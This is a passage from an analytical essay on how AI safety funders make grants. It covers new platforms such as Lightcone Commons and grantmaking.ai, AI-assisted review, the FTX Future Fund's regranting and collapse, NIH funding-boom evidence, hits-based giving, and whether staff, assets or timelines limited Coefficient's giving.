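Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants. Evaluators get 2% of the money directed through them, and the platform keeps 3%, which also covers payments and legal checks for donors who want them. Habryka expected the first round to move $15 million to $25 million, with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Fees on $20 million would come to $1 million, of which evaluators would share $400,000 if they chose all the grants. By November the platform had settled the round's grants.

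Paying evaluators a percentage rewards them more for raising money than for studying small applications carefully. An evaluator who persuades donors to hand over another $2 million earns $40,000, while one who spends ten extra hours on an application for $25,000 earns at most $500 from that grant. Good evaluators may do the work anyway, because donors can read their reasoning and reward care with more money next time. But the fee gives them little direct reason to look for small, obscure projects, which large funders are most likely to miss.

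Habryka plans a funding round every three months, with decisions two months after each deadline. A group that applies just before the deadline waits two months, and one that misses it by a day waits five. For urgent projects, donors can give trusted people a budget to spend without waiting for a round. If one of these "direct grantors" gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round refills the grantor's budget. Backing a promising project early leaves the grantor with less to spend on others only if the round doesn't support it too.

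Applying to Lightcone Commons takes little work. *Apply for funding* lists four parts: what the applicant is doing, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. The platform also imported applications recently submitted to Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Donors with narrower interests can use the same system, as Ought does for its fund supporting projects that help people reason better. Applicants to that fund also enter the main round, according to *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

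The platform's openness creates risks. Donors can withdraw before a round ends, so nobody knows the budget until then. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same platform, but because no donor or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make, a single donor can fund a project that most evaluators consider harmful.

### grantmaking.ai

Another platform, grantmaking.ai, is aimed at donors with few contacts in the field. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database of organisations and individuals working on AI safety, who can update their own profiles with details such as how long their money will last. Experienced reviewers publish their top picks and explain them. Brooks hopes that a donor with $500,000 could quickly find perhaps 15 projects that several trusted people recommend and that still need money.

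To test the database, Brooks and Manifund planned a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, with decisions within weeks and all applications and reviews public. An anonymous donor is paying for both the platform and the round. The round would fund 20 to 200 grants. If it went well, Brooks wanted to give away about $1 million a month. That would be about $12 million a year, roughly 1% of what Coefficient expected to give in 2026.

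The database could also help with larger grants, because a grantmaker could start from a group's current finances and three careful reviews. Brooks also wants reviewers to build a public record, so that funders can give the best ones a budget or hire them. That would be an inexpensive way to find out whether people who narrowly miss a funder's hiring standard have good judgement.

When a reader asked about the platform's possible harms, Brooks named three: low-quality reviews could steer money to damaging projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants could start competing for popularity. He thought all three were manageable but had not yet decided how to handle negative comments. If reviewers publish only praise, a donor can't tell a project that nobody has examined from one that several people examined and disliked.

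### AI tools in grant review

Funders have begun using AI to help read applications. In the comments on Habryka's post, someone who works on the S-process wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had built AI into the 2026 process in perhaps five to ten ways. One tool checks recommenders' notes for seven features that the most useful past notes had, and suggests improvements. The checklist is optional, but a recent recommender seems to have mistaken it for a required way to judge proposals. Habryka dislikes this approach and intends to rebuild the tools. At Lightcone Commons, a screening team reads and labels each application, and then evaluators get a generous AI allowance and decide how to use it.

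As part of broader plans, Brooks expects AI agents to keep profiles up to date, sort incoming applications, warn when a group is running out of money and match projects to donors. He thinks the main obstacle is that the necessary information is scattered across private emails and conversations.

None of these groups appears to have published a test of whether AI improves their decisions or how many hours it saves. If AI cut the time spent on each failed proposal from five hours to one, each new grant in the earlier illustration would take 70 hours instead of 110, and the grantmaker could move $5.1 million a year instead of $3.3 million. Renewals would speed up less, because few of them fail.

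Part of that gain might disappear as applicants use AI too. With it, they can send more proposals and make weak plans look as polished as strong ones. Grantmakers would then learn less from the written proposals and would have to rely more on references, past work and conversations.

Funders could test the tools on old applications by hiding the original decisions, having the AI produce a shortlist, and comparing it with the one people made. The most useful cases would be projects that the AI rejected but that later did well. A tool that saves 40 hours per grant isn't worth using if it regularly rejects people like Jason Gross, whose $10,000 request grew into a company.

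### Comparison with a central staff

The table compares these arrangements with funds whose own managers or staff make the decisions.

| Arrangement | Time to a decision | Grant size | Money moved or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regranting | About 72 hours after a regrantor's proposal | $185,000 on average | $31 million by mid-June 2022 |
| Manifund | Days, at best | $15,000 on average | $5.1 million since 2023 |
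| S-process | About five months in 2026 | $16,000 to $2 million in 2025 | $34.3 million in 2025 |
| Lightcone Commons | Two to five months | No fixed range | $15 million to $25 million expected in round one |
| grantmaking.ai | Weeks | $5,000 to $50,000 | $1 million planned |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 29 days (median) | $37,000 on average | $12.2 million, January 2022 to April 2023 |
| Astralis Foundation's 2026 call | Up to eight weeks | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | About $10 million planned |

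The Long-Term Future Fund's figures come from Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. The last row comes from Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for projects on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

Outside decision-makers are not always faster. The S-process takes longer than the Astralis call, which a foundation runs itself. The Future Fund's 72 hours also exclude the time regrantors spent finding and judging a project. Staff can move quickly too. Longview Philanthropy promises in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that its grantmakers can act on urgent opportunities within days, and Coefficient took 12 days on its $10 million grant to Tsimerman's institute. The fast arrangements all have money ready and need few people to agree. A central funder can get much of this speed by giving its own grantmakers larger discretionary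 budgets.

A grantmaker's cost as a share of the money they move depends mostly on the size of the grants. Suppose a grantmaker costs $400,000 a year, including office and support staff. If they move $30 million, mostly in renewals, that is 1.3%, well below Lightcone Commons' standard 5%. If they move $6 million in small new grants, it is nearly 7%. Outside evaluators are therefore most cost-effective for small grants, which take the most staff time per dollar. Manifund's regrantors already handle many of these, but at $15,000 each it would take over 66,000 grants to move $1 billion.

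Part-time evaluators would struggle to run founder searches. At three hours a week, the 400 hours in the earlier illustration would take someone more than two and a half years. But a regrantor may already know the right person and have little need to search. One of the Future Fund's regrantors reported that their first grant led someone from the start-up world to found a nonprofit. The fund had hoped its open call would attract such people from outside its circle, but most good applications came from people already working in its areas of interest or in the effective altruism movement. It then planned to experiment with recruiting founders itself.

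### New judgement, or the same people?

Some people have roles in more than one of these arrangements. Thomas Larsen and Habryka both helped write the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants in 2022 and early 2023. Larsen is now a regrantor at Manifund, and Habryka selects Lightcone Commons' evaluators, except those whom donors bring. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he had taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times before joining the first Lightcone round as an evaluator. Austin Chen founded Manifund, gives grants through it and advises grantmaking.ai. Marcus Abramovitch, who doubted that the field was short of grantmakers, is also a Manifund regrantor.

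Much of the money also goes to the same organisations. Lightcone Infrastructure received $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and $135,000 from Manifund's regrantors, and it now runs a platform where some of those donors choose grants. All five regrantors who backed Forethought did so in the same month. They may have reached the same view independently, but the later ones could see who had already given, so the five grants are weaker evidence for another donor than five separate investigations would be.

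Adding people from one network still adds grantmaking hours, and the Future Fund found that it can reach projects the staff would have missed. But it protects less against mistakes that the whole network shares.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness recommenders provide the clearest evidence that different people choose different grants. Only they supported the $170,000 grant to a responsible-AI lab at Cornell University and the $195,000 grant to the AI & Democracy Foundation. The fund would probably not have made these grants if it had filled the three fairness places with more people like its main recommenders, though they may be better or worse than the grants the main group preferred.

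## Whether fast funding supports weak projects

A funder that gives money away faster may get less for each dollar, for any of four reasons. Funders usually pay for the best projects they know of first, so extra money goes to weaker ones even if staff review every proposal carefully. Staff in a hurry may miss faults they would have found with another week of questions. Money that is easy to get also attracts people who care little about AI safety but know what a funder wants to hear. And when funders compete for the same few researchers, some of the extra money only raises the price of work that would have happened anyway.

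Each problem would leave different signs in a funder's records and needs a different remedy.

| Problem | What the records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker next-best projects | Grants near the funding bar achieve less, however long the review took | A higher bar, or more founders |
| Missed faults | Among similar projects, those with a quick review fail more often, for reasons the funder could have discovered | More hours per grant |
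| Tailored pitches | Many applicants have no earlier work on the subject and do little once paid | Proof of past work, payment in stages |
| Higher prices | Budgets grow faster than staff numbers or output | Slower growth, or recruits from outside the field |

If a funder doubles its budget, halves its review time and then sees more failures, it can't tell from the failures alone which change caused them. Comparing similar grants, some reviewed in a week and others in three months, would help, unless staff had reviewed the strongest-looking applications fastest.

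### Grants made in 2022

The Future Fund gave away about $132 million in less than four months. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* puts the fund's total awards at $150 million to $200 million.

In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund's staff thought well of most of the regrants, but the projects had barely started. They planned to review quality more systematically after the regranting trial ended in the autumn. FTX collapsed in November, and the staff don't appear to have published the review.

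People were already worried about tailored pitches before the collapse. In April 2022 a writer called CitizenTen described people boasting that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause, and had heard of online groups that shared ways to game applications. The post also criticised a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions. The stories about applicants are second-hand, and CitizenTen didn't estimate how many grants went to such people.

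In November 2026, Young (2026) wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field might be back in a period much like 2022, and asked what had gone wrong apart from the fraud. He had heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor had given money to people they found attractive. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that the major errors were ones of omission, which implies that failing to fund good projects did more harm than funding bad ones.

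Chen also questioned the Future Fund's policy of keeping its regrantors' names private. Defenders had argued in 2022 that applicants would otherwise study a regrantor's writing and design a proposal to match it. Chen respected the reasoning but thought secrecy might not have worked. If a regrantor's friends knew about the budget anyway, secrecy mostly hurt strangers, who didn't know whom to contact. Manifund, by contrast, names its regrantors.

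Young asked which grants were most harmful, but he and Chen wrote all of the first five comments and neither named one. Their discussion helps in deciding what to investigate but gives little evidence of how common the problems were.

The Long-Term Future Fund made a much better documented mistake in July 2022, when it gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. The grant's main evaluator later agreed, in the discussion of *Review of past grants*, that the developer didn't seem to have done much with the money and that the grant looked bad in retrospect. He added that the fund made the grant when funding was most abundant and good opportunities were extremely hard to find.

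His explanation suggests a weak next-best project more than a hurried review. The developer also seems unlikely to have tailored the pitch, because someone at the fund believed the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund could have limited its loss by paying in stages, but its representative said agreeing on criteria for each payment takes a lot of effort and could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

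Even a successful game would have been hard to evaluate. A well-known game about an AI that makes paperclips drew more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. Another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that the game was worth over $100,000.

### What the collapse did to grantees

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022. In an open letter, reported in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. People who had left jobs or hired staff because they had been promised a grant had to find other money quickly.

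In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022), Open Philanthropy invited grantees affected by FTX's collapse to apply for help. It reports that it eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees move to other work, on top of its support for affected organisations. But it also had to spread its own money across more applicants. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced that it would raise its bar for funding this kind of work, and it paused new long-term funding while it decided by how much. The collapse therefore also hurt applicants who had never taken money from FTX.

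Grantees who had already received their money faced clawbacks, or demands from the bankruptcy estate to return it. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations. By 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. The lawyers thought the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, but many people with grants under $50,000 still received letters.

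BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues* reported that Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* then announced that those projects would leave to operate separately. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds, although it had passed the original donation on to charities in May 2022, months before FTX collapsed.

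The deadline for American claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. For the two years before that, a cautious grantee had reason to leave money unspent in case the estate tried to reclaim it. A reader of Open Philanthropy's emergency call had suggested that Open Philanthropy promise to cover clawbacks, to spare people stress and needless caution, but acknowledged that this might encourage more claims.

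More careful review of projects would not have prevented any of this, because studying a law student's research plan reveals nothing about fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange. Young thinks Coefficient should have paid for investigations of the large donors, both Bankman-Fried and its own funders, Moskovitz and Tuna. That would have required different skills and a willingness to upset wealthy people. Speed probably made the damage somewhat worse, because the fund had quickly started many projects that had no other donor, but its slower grants would have disappeared too.

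### How much worse are the next-best projects?

Better data exist on science funding than on AI safety funding. In 2009 an economic stimulus law unexpectedly gave the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25 billion to $30 billion. That year the NIH used part of the money to fund 3,869 proposals that had good review scores but had missed the cut-off for ordinary funding.

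*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these projects with ones funded from the regular budget. Both groups had been through peer review, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of moving down the list. The extra projects produced papers with 13.8% less citation impact per dollar, and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the most cited 5%. But they were at least as likely to produce a paper. The NIH lost some value by going further down its list, but the extra projects were far from useless.

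In another comparison, of small companies that won NIH awards, Gowder reports that 19 funded with stimulus money did about as well as 479 funded from the regular budget, or only slightly worse. Nineteen companies are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

The NIH's low-ranked grants have also contributed to important discoveries. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study he and three colleagues did of 27 years of awards. They identified the 40% of grants with the weakest review scores and looked for links to drugs approved this century. Patents for 14 drugs directly acknowledged support from those grants, and more than half of the approved drugs had patents citing at least one paper the grants had funded. A citation doesn't prove that a drug depended on the paper, but it would be hard to argue that the low-ranked grants were worthless.

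Reviewers may also be poor at ranking good proposals. Lab Manager's *Peer Review System for Awarding NIH Grants Is Flawed* describes a reanalysis of 102,740 funded grants, in which projects with better scores were more productive on average, but only by a tiny amount. More review would add little if reviewers are choosing among proposals that are all fairly strong. The result doesn't apply to proposals the NIH rejected.

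AI safety funders can't assume a loss as small as 13.8%. The NIH chose from thousands of proposals by trained scientists with university labs, and already had approved projects waiting when the money arrived. AI safety has far fewer established groups, so quality may fall more steeply. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research has made AI systems safer.

Funders can expand the groups they already support, but this has its own drawback. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* examines successful researchers at one leading American institution. A 10% increase in a researcher's funding was associated with about 3.3% more papers and 1.1% lower average quality. The extra money still added output, but much less per dollar than the average.

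### What happened when the NIH doubled its budget

The NIH's annual budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 76% increase after inflation, and then almost stopped growing. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) compared applications, grants and jobs before, during and after the increase. The table gives their figures for new projects under the agency's main type of research grant.

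| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

During the boom, the NIH made more and larger grants. Applications rose too, so the success rate hardly changed. After 2003 the applications kept coming, partly because scientists who feared losing their labs each submitted more proposals. They spent more time writing and had less time to review one another's work.

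Young researchers suffered most when growth stopped. Established scientists had used the money to hire many more postdocs (junior researchers on temporary contracts), while the number of scientists running their own labs barely changed. The people trained during the boom were then competing for too few permanent positions.

It is hard to find a jump in research to match the doubling of the NIH's budget. The number of biomedical papers from American labs grew at a steady rate after 1999. An earlier study compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one, and found that winning had only a small effect on how much they published. But Freeman and Van Reenen had no similar agency with a flat budget to compare the NIH with, so they couldn't tell how much research the doubling added.

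They argue that the NIH would have gained more from a gradual increase, because disruption rises faster than the amount of growth. Suppose the disruption equals the square of the number of labs opened in a year. Opening ten labs in one year causes 100 units of disruption, but opening two a year for five years causes only 20 in total.

This is a good argument against a donor giving AI safety organisations a huge budget for two years and then leaving. It is less persuasive against fast growth when the donor expects transformative AI within three years, because much of the benefit of a gradual increase would arrive too late. Such a donor could still reduce the damage by promising money for long enough that organisations can shrink slowly. AI safety went through a smaller version of the NIH's boom and squeeze in 2022 and 2023, with almost no warning.

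### When money raises pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and universities can't train more scientists quickly. Using US survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that scientists' pay rose significantly when the government spent more on research, especially in fields tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel points out in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such increase. This makes it less likely that the increase was part of a general rise in engineers' pay.

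Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of how well research funding works might be 30% to 50% too high because they count higher pay for the same scientists as if it were more research. He did not find that this share of the money was wasted.

Suppose donors give AI safety groups 20% more for salaries and average pay rises by 10%. The groups can then employ about 9% more people, so less than half of the extra money pays for more work. Groups without a new grant would also have to pay more to keep their staff. Goolsbee describes the same problem for private companies, which had to compete with government-funded projects for engineers.

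Higher pay is more useful if it brings new people into the field. AI safety groups can recruit software engineers and academics who already have most of the necessary skills, so the supply of workers may respond to higher pay faster than the supply of physicists did. However, AI companies can often outbid safety groups. A funder could check whether groups are bringing in new people by asking how many of their new employees came from other safety groups.

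Wage increases don't make research funding a bad investment overall. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied major changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. They estimate returns of 140% to 210% on research outside defence, mostly through higher productivity in the long run. Those gains may come too late for AI safety donors with short timelines.

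### Why some funders accept many failures

In hits-based giving, a funder supports projects that will probably fail if a success could be very valuable. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares this approach to venture capital, where a few successful companies are meant to pay for all the others. An idea for a new law might be ignored or might change national policy. A funder that insisted on strong evidence of success would never support it.

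The evaluator of the video game grant made this defence too. Most software start-ups produce nothing of lasting value, he wrote, and $100,000 pays for only about two to five months of an engineer's time at market rates. In his experience, new ventures commonly waste that much.

Manifund has the most striking examples of small early grants that did well. In August 2023, four of its regrantors gave a total of $143,000 to the future founders of Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calculates that its early "stake" would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme had cost. It also cites a $7,200 grant that let the philosopher Rob Long spend five weeks studying whether AI systems could be conscious.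 He founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised over $2 million.

The Timaeus calculation uses money raised as a measure of good done, but Coefficient was paying for Resolution's whole team and plans, and nobody knows yet what they will achieve. Timaeus might also have found its first funding elsewhere. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson thinks Timaeus probably would have received its later grants anyway, and credits Manifund with helping it start several months sooner. That is a smaller achievement than creating the organisation, but months can be valuable when AI is advancing quickly. A fair calculation would count those months and the chance that Timaeus would otherwise have given up.

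A few major successes are also weak evidence of a funder's skill. Suppose 2% of a good funder's grants become major successes. If it makes 50 grants, it has a 36% chance of no major success. A funder with half that success rate has a 40% chance of at least one from the same number of grants. Donors therefore need to see a long record of grants, including the failures, before they can tell luck from judgement. MATS and Timaeus are evidence that small grants can lead to something big, but not of how often that happens.

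One reader of *Review of past grants* wanted funders to label hits-based grants when they make them, because otherwise a funder can later describe any failed grant as a deliberate risk.

### When speed is worth a lower success rate

Suppose a grant costs $100,000 and a successful project is worth $1 million to the funder. A careful review takes four months, and 30% of the projects it approves succeed. The delay reduces the value of a success by 10%, and one project in five falls through while waiting, in which case the funder keeps its money. The average gain per project is then

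0.8 × (0.30 × $900,000 − $100,000) = $136,000

A funder that decides within a week loses nothing to delay, so it does better whenever

p × $1,000,000 − $100,000 > $136,000

where p is its success rate. It comes out ahead if more than 23.6% of its projects succeed. The next table shows how the break-even rate depends on the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Success rate needed for a quick decision |
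|---|---|
| Delay has no cost | 30% |
| Delay reduces value by 10% and a fifth of projects fall through | 23.6% |
| The same, and a quick review takes a third of the staff time | 14.5% |
| The same delay costs, but one quick grant in 20 does $1 million of harm that careful review would prevent | 28.6% |

The third row applies only if staff time is scarce. If a careful review takes 60 hours and a quick one takes 20, the grantmaker can make three quick grants in the time one careful grant takes. If enough similar projects are waiting, each quick grant then needs to gain only about $45,000. The second row applies to a funder with idle staff or no other good projects.

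In the last row, a small risk of serious harm removes almost all the benefit of speed. Funders can therefore spend less time predicting whether a project will succeed, but should be more reluctant to reduce screening for possible harm. The Future Fund's staff took roughly this approach to regrants.

These calculations support quick decisions on small first grants, particularly for people who have other job offers. They are a weaker argument for approving $20 million in a week, because established organisations rarely disappear during a longer review and a mistake costs much more. A funder can also pay for the first six months quickly, then investigate carefully before making a large grant. If the first grant fails, the funder has lost little money and has learned something about the people.

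Funders can also guard against tailored pitches without spending much time. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested asking applicants for proof of novel work, such as a thoughtful write-up or a small side project on the problem they want to solve. That would discourage people who had only learned the right phrases, though it would also exclude some capable newcomers. Funders can also share what they know about dishonest applicants. Mowshowitz thinks the Survival and Flourishing Fund has been unusually good at shutting out people who try to game its process, and hopes Lightcone Commons will be too.

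Honest organisations can also adapt to what donors want. Another commenter was less worried about students scamming a free trip than about charities that avoid criticising AI companies because they hope for donations from those companies' staff. A funder would have trouble detecting this in a single application, since the proposal could be excellent even if the group had stopped criticising AI companies.

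### What funders have not published

No major AI safety funder appears to publish a failure rate for its grants. Someone who examined EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund and several others, found in 2022 that it had received about $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessment of their results, although a review of about two dozen grants from one fund did exist. The critic who wrote about the video game said there were numerous worse cases, including researchers who had published nothing, but did not say how many, or out of what total.

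Funders already have some of the information they would need. Long-Term Future Fund grantees send progress reports every six months. A fund manager agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations, but said it had commissioned some and was unhappy with the results. Commenters suggested spending between 2% and 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation, or asking grantees to fill in a short form and auditing a random sample. A large funder could begin with a much smaller share. For example, 0.2% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to give in 2026 would be $2 million, enough for five full-time evaluators at $400,000 each.

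The most useful study would test whether quick reviews miss more faults, which nobody seems to have measured for AI safety grants. Grantmakers could record how many hours each investigation took, what chance of success they expected and what they thought might go wrong. Two years later, outside evaluators could compare quick and slow grants of a similar size and type, and also look at what rejected applicants had done. Funders could also choose at random which borderline proposals to investigate further. The Future Fund, which assigned its regranting places partly at random, was well placed to run such a comparison before it lost its funding.

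## What the spending record says about staffing, absorption, money and timelines

No experiment has tested whether extra grantmakers raise AI safety spending, but Coefficient's history offers some rough substitutes. All three of its technical grantmakers left in 2021, its available assets fell by about half in 2022, and its technical team tripled in the year to late 2025. If a single factor had set the pace of giving throughout, giving should have tracked that factor through each change.

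### Giving, staff, assets and timelines since 2015

The giving figures are Coefficient's, except for 2017, when the figure covers all donors to the field.

| Year | Giving | Technical AI grantmakers | Assets and donors | Published views on timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | First AI safety grants | One at first | – | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years |
| 2017 | About $9 million (whole field) | – | – | – |
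| 2019 | Over $200 million, all causes | About two | – | Three reports in progress |
| 2020 | Over $200 million, all causes | Three, plus half of a fourth person's time | – | Reports on timelines come out |
| 2021 | Over $400 million, all causes | All three leave | – | – |
| 2022 | Over $650 million, all causes; about $25 million technical | Nobody in overall charge until late in the year | Assets fall by about half; FTX collapses | Cotra's median moves from about 2050 to about 2040 |
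| 2023 | Over $750 million, all causes; about $25 million technical by October | Cotra, then one more | Assets regain half their losses | – |
| 2024 | $46 million technical | About two late in the year | Good Ventures leaves some areas | – |
| 2025 | Over $400 million for AI, including $157 million technical | Team of six by November, three of them investigating grants | Good Ventures nears its planned long-run pace | Berger notes that timelines seem to have shortened |
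| 2026 | Over $1 billion planned for AI | Still recruiting | Good Ventures wants to give faster | AI teams expect transformative AI sooner |

The early staffing history and the technical totals for 2022 and 2023 come from Cotra, who ran the technical programme from late 2022 until 2024. The staff count for 2024 is inferred from Mendel's report that the team had roughly tripled by late 2025.

The giving column has only all-cause totals for 2019 to 2021, so it isn't one continuous series. Technical research received less than 40% of the AI money in 2025. Governance and fieldbuilding received most of the rest, but there is no comparable series of annual figures for them.

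80,000 Hours says the $1 billion for 2026 is for AI alone, but in Coefficient's spring hiring post the figure also covers biosecurity. If the post is right and biosecurity gets, say, $150 million, AI giving will be a little over twice the 2025 figure instead of two and a half times.

Multi-year grants also distort the totals. Open Philanthropy's largest recommended grant in 2019 was five years of funding to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was then running it, explained in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that he had already counted the grant in the review for 2018. Growth measured from 2019 will look faster if that year's total leaves out its largest grant.

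### A smaller team that gave away more

If investigators' time was the limit, technical giving should have dropped after the 2021 departures. For a while before Cotra took over, Karnofsky handled the larger grants himself, including those to Redwood Research, and Asya Bergal handled the smaller ones.

Yet technical giving didn't fall. In October 2023, Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and that she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. Both figures were considerably higher than in the several years before 2022, when more people worked on technical grants. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that fewer grantmakers means less money.

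The grant records for 2022 help explain how it happened. They list $14.5 million for alignment projects using deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and $10.7 million for Redwood. The total, $25.2 million, is about as much as Cotra's estimate for the whole year, although she may have defined "technical" differently. The first item probably came from a request for proposals that Nick Beckstead, one of the three people who left, had started, so grants were probably still coming from the old team's work after the team had gone. The second was a large grant to a group that Open Philanthropy already funded, and Karnofsky, a chief executive, had taken charge of it in addition to his own job.

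The same concentration appears across what Open Philanthropy then called its longtermist portfolio, which covered AI, biosecurity and building a community of people to work on them. An outside count of the grants listed for the 18 months from July 2021 found 142, worth about $235 million. Ten of them accounted for $129 million. A funder with spending this concentrated can lose staff and still keep its total up, as long as someone senior has time for the biggest grants. But smaller projects, and ones nobody has thought of yet, become less likely to get funded.

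Cotra wrote that technical AI safety giving was far below where it should be and could "pretty readily double or more" with more capacity to evaluate grants, do research and run operations. She also believed her team was shorter of capacity than the other teams working on catastrophic risks. She was advertising jobs at the time, so her estimate needs checking against what happened next.

If giving continued at the same rate for the last two months of 2023, the year's total was about $30 million. In 2024 it rose by about half, to $46 million, although the team hardly grew. Cotra moved to tracking AI capabilities, a search for a senior outsider failed, and Favaloro took over late in the year. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that about $25 million went to better tests of what AI agents can do, the subject of a public call for proposals that Open Philanthropy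 had issued the year before. As in 2022, one set of projects received over half of the year's technical funding. Public calls seem to have let a very small team give away far more than it could have by searching for projects one at a time.

### Halved assets and a higher bar

If money limits spending, giving should fall when the donor's wealth falls. In May 2022, Karnofsky and Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that they aimed to roughly double Open Philanthropy's giving that year, from over $400 million, and to triple it by 2025. Its available assets then lost almost half their value, largely because Meta's share price had fallen.

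Open Philanthropy's giving still rose, to over $650 million, but this was about $150 million short of its target. A cut in global health funding accounts for the shortfall. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to charities recommended by GiveWell but reduced this to $350 million. Its longtermist giving grew that year.

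Berger later explained why a loss of assets affects health grants more than catastrophic risk grants. Open Philanthropy thinks most of its health opportunities are about equally good, so many are close to the funding bar and a small rise in the bar rules them out. Its opportunities in catastrophic risks vary much more, with some far above the bar and others far below it, so the same rise changes fewer funding decisions.

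The pause on longtermist commitments after FTX's collapse in November 2022 covered most AI grants, with exceptions for urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any future funding bar. Karnofsky attributed the pause to the fall in Meta's share price, the growing number of people seeking money, and the loss of FTX as a donor. The pause ended in early 2023, once he had worked out a new bar.

He did this by ranking past grants:

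1. Team leaders ranked nearly all of the longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, and Karnofsky merged their lists and divided the result into tiers.
2. He estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted its longtermist money to last 20 to 50 years.
3. He compared that budget with the cost of funding every grant down to a given tier.
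4. Open Philanthropy then decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth under certain conditions.

About 40% of the money from the previous 18 months had gone to grants in the top four tiers and 70% to grants in the top five. Karnofsky took 55% as a reasonable estimate of the share that would have met the new bar. He still expected longtermist giving to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. For that to happen, the pool of projects above the bar had to grow by about 80%. Berger later estimated that the pool had been growing by about 50% a year, a rate that would produce that much growth in roughly 18 months.

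One condition for fifth-tier grants was that they shouldn't take too long to investigate. Two equally good projects could therefore get different funding decisions because one needed more of a grantmaker's time, so the funding bar for these grants partly reflected the staff shortage.

The budget itself wasn't tight. If a donor earns a real return r on its investments and wants to use everything up in T years, it can spend this share of its starting capital each year:

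annual share = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With a 5% return, a funder can spend 5.5% of its starting capital each year for 50 years, or 8% for 20 years, before the money runs out. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which implies that it was spending only about 4% a year of the money it had set aside for longtermist work.

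By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy's assets had regained half of their losses, and it had decided to roughly double its catastrophic risk spending over the next few years if it could find enough good grants. But in that year's review, Berger wrote that catastrophic risk grants hadn't increased much yet and the expansion had mostly been in staffing. A lack of money can't explain this, since Open Philanthropy could afford the planned increase.

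Another donor's money also affected the bar for grants. Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's commitments made money look plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the venue no longer met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked its owner to sell it. Berger didn't regard the lower bar itself as the mistake. He thought a funder had been spending too cautiously if it lost half of the money it expected and would still make all the same grants.

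### Staff or bigger grants in 2025?

The technical team's growth is the best test of the staffing explanation, though sources differ on how much spending rose. In autumn 2025, Mox reported $40 million for 2024 and a projection of over $130 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving later reported $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025.

On the later figures, giving grew by a factor of 3.41. If the team tripled, giving per person grew by a factor of only 1.14 (3.41 ÷ 3). This result depends heavily on how we count staff. The last column uses logarithms to divide the increase between team size and giving per person, so the first row's share is ln 3 ÷ ln 3.41.

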